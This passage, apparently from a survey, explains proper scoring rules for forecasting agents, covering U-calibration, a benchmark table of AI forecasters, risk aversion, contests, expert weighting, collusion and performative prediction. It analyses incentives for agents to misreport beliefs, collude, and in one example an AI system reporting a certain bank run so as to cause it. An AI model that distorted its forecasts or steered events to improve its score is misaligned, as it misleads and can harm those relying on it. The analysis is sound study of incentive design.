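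A different scoring rule would not remove the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper rule there is another proper rule, and a set of forecasts, such that the forecasts do as well as the base rate under the first rule and fall steadily behind it under the second. In their construction for the Brier rule, the agent is wrong 25% of the time, so its loss is 0.25 and it ties with the base rate. The second rule is the Brier dome with its top cut off flat at a height of 0.01. The dome is unchanged near 0 and 1, so reports of 0 and 1 have the same losses under both rules. The agent's average loss is therefore still 0.25, while the base rate's loss falls to 0.01. The second rule gives weight only to cut-offs within about 0.01 of either end, where the agent's overconfidence is most harmful.

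Calibration protects the user. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a user can win or lose at most 1 per event, following the agent instead of the base rate leaves them worse off by at most four times the total calibration error. To calculate that error, they find the gap between the expected and actual number of events for each number the agent reports, then add up the gaps. In the betting example, replacing the reports of 0 and 1 with 0.2 and 0.8 would make the agent calibrated. Its Brier loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.16, and no user would do worse by following it than by following the base rate.

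Users don't need perfect calibration. Suppose an agent starts from the correct base rate of 0.5 and moves each report towards the actual outcome by a different tiny amount. This can't make any user worse off. But each reported probability now appears only once, paired with an outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured calibration error is very large.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose measuring the shortfall itself. An agent's U-calibration error is its largest total shortfall against the base rate under any proper rule with losses between −1 and 1. Checking only the rules with a single cut-off gives this error to within a factor of two. On a Murphy diagram, this means finding where the agent's curve is furthest above the base rate's. A forecasting method can also keep this error smaller than calibration error. Over T events, their algorithm's expected U-calibration error grows no faster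 than √T, while no method can guarantee a calibration error that grows more slowly than about T to the power 0.528.

Single cut-offs are not enough when a question has several outcomes. An agent can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error. With four or more outcomes, no family of simple rules described by a fixed number of parameters generates all the proper rules. Anyone who compares agents on such questions has to choose a rule and can't just draw one curve per agent.

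### A table of forecasting agents

The evaluation of AlphaBet, the news-searching agent described above, shows how much the choice of scoring rule matters for current systems. Ye and colleagues tested eleven agents and a forecast of equal probabilities on Forecast-Dojo, a set of 230 events with 797 combinations of event and date. They measured the Brier loss summed over outcomes, and the logarithmic loss minus the crowd's logarithmic loss on the same question. A positive value on the second measure means that the agent did worse than the crowd.

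| Agent | Brier loss | Rank | Logarithmic loss above the crowd's | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 1 | 0.364 | 1 |
| AlphaBet, no notes between dates | 0.626 | 2 | 0.399 | 2 |
| AlphaBet, notes between dates | 0.630 | 3 | 0.413 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.653 | 4 | 0.482 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.656 | 5 | 0.468 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.663 | 6 | 0.530 | 8 |
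| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 7 | 0.507 | 7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with BLF | 0.671 | 8 | 0.458 | 4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.719 | 9 | 0.738 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 10 | 0.726 | 9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster training | 0.765 | 11 | 0.845 | 12 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 12 | 0.727 | 10 |

The two measures agree on the top three and put 57 of the 66 pairs in the same order. Of the nine pairs that change order, four involve BLF, a method in which the model writes down its current beliefs and updates them as it reads. Two others involve the forecast of equal probabilities, which comes last by Brier loss, just behind OpenForecaster, which is trained on questions generated from news articles. By the logarithmic measure, the forecast of equal probabilities beats OpenForecaster clearly and MiniMax-M2.5 narrowly.

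OpenForecaster's answer format may explain part of its fall. It names one outcome with a confidence, and the scoring program spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes. Suppose such an agent is right 60% of the time on questions with eight outcomes and always states a confidence of 0.99. Compared with assigning equal probabilities, it has a better average Brier loss (0.79 against 0.875) but a worse average logarithmic loss (2.63 against 2.08), because each wrong answer leaves the true outcome with a probability of only about 0.0014.

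BLF ranks higher, but it was also scored differently. Each agent forecast every question four times. For the other agents, Ye and colleagues scored the four forecasts separately and averaged the losses. For BLF, they averaged the forecasts first and scored the result, as its design prescribes. Averaging first lowers both losses, and it helps most when one of the four forecasts is badly wrong. If the four forecasts for an event that happens are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, averaging first reduces the Brier loss from 0.26 to 0.11 and the logarithmic loss from 1.81 to 0.39. BLF also limits its forecasts on yes-or-no questions to the range from 0.05 to 0.95. Some of its rise in rank may therefore come from protection against extreme forecasts, which any of the other agents could also have had.

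Most of these reversals could also be chance. The 95% interval for OpenForecaster's Brier loss is 0.719 to 0.809, which contains the interval for equal probabilities, 0.749 to 0.792. On the logarithmic measure, the intervals are 0.742 to 0.957 and 0.624 to 0.830, which also overlap. The logarithmic measure is slightly improper because of its floor of 0.001, and it leaves out questions without a crowd forecast, so the two columns do not cover exactly the same questions.

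The choice of questions can also change how agents rank. On FutureX, a second benchmark with 343 questions, OpenForecaster had a slightly lower Brier loss than BLF, 0.583 compared with 0.592. On Forecast-Dojo, BLF was ahead by 0.094.

### What benchmarks report

Most current forecasting benchmarks for AI systems use the Brier rule. Ye and colleagues report accuracy and Brier loss on both of their benchmarks and add the logarithmic measure only on Forecast-Dojo. Results on ForecastBench, which keeps adding new questions, are also given as Brier losses. *Foresight Arena* quotes ForecastBench losses of 0.096 for expert human forecasters and about 0.121 for the general public.

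*Foresight Arena* uses the Brier loss and an "Alpha Score", which is the Brier loss of the market price minus the agent's own. The two measures always rank agents that forecast the same markets in the same order, because each agent's loss is subtracted from the same number. The Alpha Score helps when agents answer different questions, since it partly corrects for how hard the questions were. It does not test whether a different scoring rule would change the ranking.

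Another benchmark, Prediction Arena, ranks models by their trading profits. According to *Foresight Arena*, six models traded for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31% on the exchange Kalshi, while their losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Profit depends on the timing and size of each bet as well as on the forecasts, so a ranking by profit can differ from a ranking by Brier loss for reasons unrelated to the choice of proper rule.

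### How to check a ranking

Someone who has two agents' forecasts can find out in a few steps whether the choice of rule matters for them.

1. Score both agents on the same events, with forecasts made at the same time. Treat missing forecasts and repeated runs in the same way for both. In Hoessly's simulations with 300 events, 95% of the Brier losses of a perfect forecaster fell between 0.144 and 0.190, so two perfect forecasters tested on separate sets of events could easily differ by 0.02.

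2. Calculate the difference in loss for each event under the Brier and logarithmic rules, then average the differences and find their standard error. Several forecasts of one event share an outcome, so resample whole events when estimating the error, as Ye and colleagues do. By the estimate in *Foresight Arena*, detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over the market with 80% probability takes about 350 yes-or-no forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

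3. Remove the few events with the largest differences and repeat the comparison. If the order under the logarithmic rule changes, it depended on a handful of extreme reports. They may still matter, but the reader of the ranking should know about them.

4. If the events have yes-or-no outcomes, draw both Murphy curves. If one is never above the other, every proper rule gives the same order on this record. If they cross, note the cut-offs at which each agent is ahead, and check with resampled events that the crossing is not an accident.

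5. Adjust both agents' reports for calibration, using a separate set of events, and compare them again. If the rules now agree, the reversal came from miscalibration, which a simple correction can fix. If they still disagree, the agents may know different things, and a combination of their forecasts may be better than either.

6. If the order still depends on the rule, choose the rule whose weight lies where the users' decisions have their cut-offs. With more than two outcomes there is no complete set of curves to look at, so choose the main rule before seeing the results and publish the losses under at least one other.

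## When the agent's aim is not its expected score

A proper rule makes honest reporting the best choice for an agent that wants the lowest expected loss and cannot affect the event. An agent that dislikes risk, wants to win a contest or can influence the event may do better by reporting something other than its true belief. Replacing the Brier rule with another proper rule rarely removes this incentive, but it can change the size of the misreport, and some of the known fixes work only with certain rules.

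### Risk aversion

Suppose a client pays an agent minus its loss, and the agent values a payment r at −exp(−r). Economists often use this function for people who dislike risk, because it gives a loss more weight than an equal gain. If the agent believes 0.8 and reports 0.8 under the Brier rule, it loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.72 changes these losses to about 0.08 and 0.52. The expected loss rises by 0.0064, but the larger possible loss falls enough that this agent prefers to report 0.72.

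For any smooth proper rule, the best report q solves

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(−k[L(q, 0) − L(q, 1)]),

where k is the size of the stakes, 1 in the example. Under the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules the bracket is positive whenever q is above one half, so the odds in the report are lower than the odds in the belief. The table gives the best report for a belief of 0.8.

| Stakes | Brier | Spherical | Logarithmic |
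|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| As above | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Ten times | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The Brier rule seems to do best, but most of its lead over the logarithmic rule comes from scale. If we halve the logarithmic losses, so that both rules penalize a small error near 0.5 equally, the report under the logarithmic rule rises from 0.67 to 0.716. The stakes affect the report far more than the choice of rule does. Low stakes bring the report close to the agent's belief, but they also give the agent less reason to think about the question.

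A client who knew the agent's utility function could correct for it exactly. Here a payment of −ln(1 + Brier loss) would have a utility of −(1 + Brier loss), so the agent would report its belief. Clients rarely know the utility function, but Chambers, Healy and Lambert show in *Dual Scoring* that an upper limit on the agent's risk aversion is enough for an approximate correction. Given that limit, the client can turn any proper rule into one that always keeps the agent's report as close to its belief as the client likes.

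### Paying in chances of a prize

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing the agent's attitude to risk. The client draws a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and pays a fixed prize if the agent's loss is smaller than that number. An agent with a Brier loss of 0.04 therefore has a 96% chance of winning. Because the agent gets either the prize or nothing, any agent who wants the prize wants the highest chance of winning it. That chance is 1 minus the expected loss, so the agent maximizes it by reporting honestly.

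The method requires losses between 0 and 1. The Brier and spherical rules already meet this requirement, but the logarithmic rule does so only if the client limits the reports and rescales the losses.

An agent with a stake in the event can still gain by misreporting, as Tsakas (2021) explains in *Identification of misreported beliefs*. Suppose a Democrat thinks her candidate has an even chance of winning, and she would enjoy the prize 1.5 times as much if the candidate won. Her losses then count 1.5 times as heavily in that case, so by the weighting result her best report is 0.6 under every strictly proper rule.

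Tsakas offers a test that shows the direction of this misreporting but not its size. After the report, the experimenter lets her choose between two coin tosses. The first pays for either both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign or neither. The second pays for exactly one of them. If she prefers the first toss, her report was higher than her belief, and if she prefers the second, it was lower.

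### How people respond to the prize

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the prize method on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a participant saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the red one would be selected, which ranged from 20% to 80%. The first task was to report that chance, so any other answer was false. The prize was $8, and the chance of winning it followed the Brier rule.

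About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment, and all of them read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. In one version, the screen also showed the chance of winning with each urn for any report the participant considered. A second version added a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third version gave no figures about the incentives.

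| Version | False reports, all rounds | When the chance was 50% | At other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Figures and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the extra false reports were shifted towards 50%. When the true chance was not 50%, 28.3% of reports fell between the true chance and 50% if participants saw the incentives, compared with 5.8% if they did not. In a fourth version, participants learned the incentives only from feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

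Risk aversion would also produce reports near 50% under the ordinary Brier payment, but the prize method should remove that motive, and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports. A more likely reason is that a misreport lowers the overall chance of winning only slightly, while improving it if the less likely color comes up. A participant who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 70% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning if the urn turns out to be blue from 36% to 51%. Some participants wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance whichever urn came up. Danz and colleagues also offered the same pairs of chances without asking for any belief, and most people did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

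The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants were given no figures on the incentives, men were more overconfident, which helped to explain the gap, as in the original study. The difference in confidence disappeared when participants were given the figures, and confidence no longer helped to explain the gap.

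Another proper rule could not penalize every misreport heavily. If losses must lie between 0 and 1, the slope of the honest loss must stay between −1 and 1, so the weight function adds up to at most 2 over all beliefs. The Brier rule reaches this maximum, with a weight of 2 everywhere. A different rule can penalize small errors more near one belief only by penalizing them less near others. The spherical rule, for instance, would lower the chance of winning by 1.05 percentage points where the Brier rule lowers it by 1.

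Hiding the figures worked better than any other change in the experiment. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), the same three economists conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared such payments with simple unpaid questions online and found that the payments did not always produce better data.

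### Contests with a single winner

Organizers of forecasting contests usually rank entrants by score and reward only those at the top. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters who believe the probability of an event is 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

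Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't change this example, because if a yes-or-no event happens, a higher report scores better under all such rules. With many events, the rule affects how one bad forecast compares with several good ones, so it can change which exaggeration works best, but entrants still have a reason to exaggerate. The winner of a 2017 college basketball contest run by the data science site Kaggle said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

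Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give strict incentives for honesty if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. If the other entries are fixed, a report on one event can win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and only these four possibilities, two different reports must win in the same cases, and an entrant who believes one of them loses nothing by submitting the other. The same argument works for any finite number of events.

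Their alternative is a lottery in which a better score raises the chance of winning. With two entrants and rewards R₁ and R₂ between 0 and 1, the first wins with probability

½ + ½(R₁ − R₂).

The reward can be 1 minus the Brier loss. The forecaster who believes 0.8 and whose rival reports 0.9 now has, by her own estimate, a 0.505 chance of winning if she honestly reports 0.8 and a 0.485 chance if she reports 1. This works for any strictly proper rule with losses between 0 and 1, so the logarithmic rule, whose losses are unbounded, again needs limits.

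The drawback is that luck plays a large role, so the forecaster with the better information in the example may win only slightly more than half the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster then wins almost certainly if there are enough events, and honesty remains the best strategy as long as entrants can't learn anything about one event from news about another.

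The lotteries can need a very large number of events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo et al., 2021) gives a case where the original guarantee required about a million events, while the basketball contest had the equivalent of 2,278. The paper shows that the lotteries need a number of events roughly proportional to the number of entrants. A contest among honest forecasters would need only a number of events that grows with the logarithm of the number of entrants, and the paper matches this with a method borrowed from machine learning.

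### Experts who compete for weight

The method comes from algorithms that follow the advice of several experts. Such an algorithm gives each expert a weight and, after every event, shifts weight towards those with lower losses. Its regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single expert. Computer scientists call it a no-regret algorithm if its regret per event shrinks to zero over time.

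A standard algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−ηL), where L is the expert's latest loss and η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. An expert who wants as much weight as possible has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an expert with a tiny share of the weight believes an event has probability 0.8, and everyone else reports 0.5. With η = 1, the expert's best report is 0.90 under the Brier rule and 1 under the logarithmic rule. The weighting makes the expert risk-seeking, because exp(−L) rises faster as the loss gets smaller.

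With the logarithmic rule and η = 1, the multiplier is the probability the expert gave to what happened, as in the improper payment for rain forecasts. This update is Bayes' rule, so the case for weighting experts by their logarithmic scores assumes that they don't care about their weight. With η = 0.1, the best reports are much closer to the belief, at 0.81 under the Brier rule and 0.82 under the logarithmic rule.

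Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, link truthful algorithms to proper scoring rules. They note that a truthful algorithm is easy to design if the designer measures success by squared error. When weights are updated linearly in the Brier loss, experts gain weight by reporting honestly, and the update favours the experts whom the designer wants to follow. If the designer measures success by the absolute error |q − x|, a linear update would reward extreme reports, because that loss is improper. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under absolute error, no algorithm with selfish experts can guarantee that the regret per event shrinks to zero, although algorithms with honest experts can.

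Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, build a truthful algorithm from a betting scheme. Each expert stakes part of its weight on its score, and the update is

new weight = old weight × (1 − η(L − L̄)),

where L̄ is the average loss of all experts, weighted by their current shares. The weights always add up to 1, and an expert's expected weight is highest when its expected loss is lowest. The scheme works for any proper loss between 0 and 1, as *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) notes. A logarithmic loss could be large enough to make a weight negative.

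The algorithm is no-regret, and on FiveThirtyEight forecasts its regret was similar to that of standard algorithms that aren't truthful. But its truthfulness guarantee covers only myopic experts, who care only about their weight after the next event. Freeman and colleagues also propose a truthful algorithm for experts who look further ahead, but their evidence that its regret diminishes comes only from experiments.

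Freeman and colleagues also have a truthful version for when the algorithm observes only some of the losses. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) points out that this version's regret over T events can grow as fast as T^(2/3), whatever the step size. The same paper presents other truthful algorithms whose regret grows only as √T, which is the best possible rate even with honest experts. According to *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024), truthful algorithms within a broad class must all amount to a betting scheme that keeps the weights nonnegative and their total constant.

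Frongillo and colleagues solve the problem of forward-looking experts by requiring only approximate honesty. They show that under the standard algorithm with a small step size, any report far from the expert's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the other experts do. Experts who avoid such reports stay close enough to their beliefs for the algorithm to have no regret, even when they care about their weight in every future round. The proofs use the Brier rule, whose reward curves downwards by the same amount at every report. Frongillo and colleagues expect the results could extend to other scoring rules but leave this for later work.

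### Collusion

Agents with different beliefs can also raise their joint reward by coordinating their reports. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, describe three agents who put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A client pays each of them $1 minus its Brier loss. If they report honestly, they receive $1.84 in total if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If they all report the average, 0.4, they receive $1.92 if it rains and $2.52 if it doesn't. They gain 8 cents in either case and can share it so that all three are better off.

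Simon French noticed this in 1985 for the Brier rule and others whose rewards curve downwards. In 2011 SangIn Chun and Ross Shachter extended it to every strictly proper rule. The dome of honest losses gives a short proof. Each report corresponds to a tangent of the dome, and the average of several different tangents is a straight line entirely above the dome. Lowering this line without tilting it until it touches the dome gives a report, at the point of contact, that reduces the group's average loss by the same amount whether or not the event happens.

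The average the group should use depends on the scoring rule, and under the Brier rule it is the ordinary average. Under the logarithmic rule, the agents should average the logarithms of their odds, which gives 0.386 in the example. Under other rules, the ordinary average can increase the group's total loss. For example, if two agents give the event probabilities of 0 and 0.2, a joint report of 0.1 raises their total spherical loss when the event happens, while a joint report of about 0.114 lowers it whether or not the event happens.

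A client who sees three identical reports may trust them too much and cannot tell which agent knows the most. An outsider could also collect the agents' honest reports, submit the average for each agent and keep the difference.

Freeman and colleagues offer two partial solutions. The first is a strictly proper payment that depends on everyone's reports. It prevents agents from gaining by collusion if all reports stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. However, they estimate that with five agents and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, it could require payments of about ten trillion dollars. The client can scale the payments down, but then the agents may earn almost the same amount whatever they report. The second solution is not strictly proper. It pays each agent partly according to which side of one half their report lies on, and partly according to the score of the group's median report. Lying can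 then do harm but never brings an advantage. It is not known whether a strictly proper payment can rule out collusion completely.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

Suppose a company asks an expert how likely each of two advertising campaigns is to succeed and then runs the more promising one. The true chances are 0.5 for campaign A and 0.1 for campaign B. If the expert is honest, the company runs A, and the expert's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the expert instead claims that A has no chance, the company runs B, which is more likely to fail, but the expert's expected loss drops to 0.09 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

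*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) characterizes all the proper rules for such situations. The company can create strict incentives if it gives every campaign some chance of running. In the simplest version, it divides the loss on the chosen campaign by the probability of choosing that campaign. If it runs A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05, it multiplies the loss by about 1.05 for A and by 20 for B. The expected loss is then the sum of the expected losses on both forecasts, 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, whichever campaign the report favours. Claiming that A has no chance would raise it to 0.59.

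The fix works with any strictly proper rule, not just Brier. But the company must sometimes run the worse campaign, and the less often it does, the larger the multiplied loss.

If the company always runs the campaign with the higher reported chance, no rule is strictly proper, because nothing tests the forecast for the other campaign. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found a reward that still gives the expert an incentive to get the better campaign chosen and to forecast honestly for the campaign that runs. If the forecast is q, the reward is 2q − q² for a success and −q² for a failure. An expert who honestly reports a chance p expects a reward of p², which is highest for the better campaign. The reward equals x − (q − x)², where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and this is the RLCR reward for language models.

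The problem is harder when a decision can have many results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts what will follow. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten results with equal probability, and a bad action leads to one poor result for certain. An honest forecast has no loss for the bad action, but for the best action its expected loss is 0.90 under the Brier rule, 0.68 under the spherical rule and 2.30 under the logarithmic rule. The expert will therefore recommend the bad action under all three.

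Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment always makes it optimal for the expert to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward the expert for forecasting only that action's expected value to the client. It cannot also reward an accurate forecast of the risk, or of any single result, because that would favour predictable actions. The payments that work amount to selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. An expert who thinks a share will be worth $0.60 buys until the price reaches $0.60, which reveals the estimate. Because the prices are the same for every action, the expert earns most by recommending the action that makes the shares most valuable.

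### Forecasts that change the event

Some forecasts, such as a public prediction that a bank will fail, directly affect the event they predict. In 1956 McCarthy explicitly assumed that forecasts have no such influence, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens without this assumption. Let f(q) be the probability of the event after the agent reports q. A report q is honest if f(q) = q, so that the forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it.

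Suppose f(q) = 0.56 + 0.2q, so that raising the report by 10 percentage points raises the chance of the event by two. The only honest report is 0.7. Under the Brier rule it has an expected loss of 0.210, but a report of 0.767 has an expected loss of 0.207. It makes the event slightly more likely and therefore easier to predict, and this outweighs the cost of the inaccuracy. At the best report, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the gap between the report and the actual probability is

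q − f(q) = −f′(q)·H′(q)/w(q),

where f′ is the strength of the influence, H′ the slope of the honest loss and w the weight function. The rule matters here, because it determines the ratio of H′ to w.

| Rule | Best report | Resulting probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.083 |
| Brier | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| Logarithmic | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.041 |
| Exponential | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.010 |

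The exponential rule in the last row has H(q) = −exp(20q)/20. Its ratio of H′ to w is −1/20 everywhere, so the gap is always one twentieth of the influence, and replacing 20 with a larger number would shrink it further. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules of this kind to prove that for yes-or-no events the gap can be as small as the client likes, if the client knows a limit on the influence. However, these rules create very uneven incentives. The rule above penalizes a small error near 0.75 about 22,000 times as much as the same error near 0.25, so an agent that learns from its score would have little reason to be accurate at the lower end. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with a guarantee of this kind has uneven incentives, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

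With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap between the best report and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier rule, this gap averaged 0.10.

Rules that differ only by an amount that depends on the outcome also stop being equivalent, because the agent can now affect the outcome. In the example, adding a penalty of 0.4 to the Brier loss whenever the event happens would make 0.7 the best report. But the client would need to know the honest report in advance to choose the right penalty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, within a particular model of how forecasts influence yes-or-no events.

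There may also be several honest reports. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts a bank run, which becomes more likely if readers expect one. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the resulting probability of a run. Under the Brier rule, however, the system does best by reporting that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to about 95%. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is about 0.97, which makes the probability about 94%. Either rule would reward the system for causing a run that a report of 0.1 would probably have avoided.

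A more promising fix is to change how the agent learns. If engineers repeatedly train it to match the frequency that followed its previous report, and treat that frequency as fixed, the agent gains nothing by influencing the event. In the first example, reports that start at 0.5 move to 0.66, 0.692 and 0.698 and settle at 0.7. This works for any strictly proper rule, because each round is an ordinary forecast of a fixed probability. But this training doesn't necessarily lead to the best honest report. In the bank example, an agent that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9.
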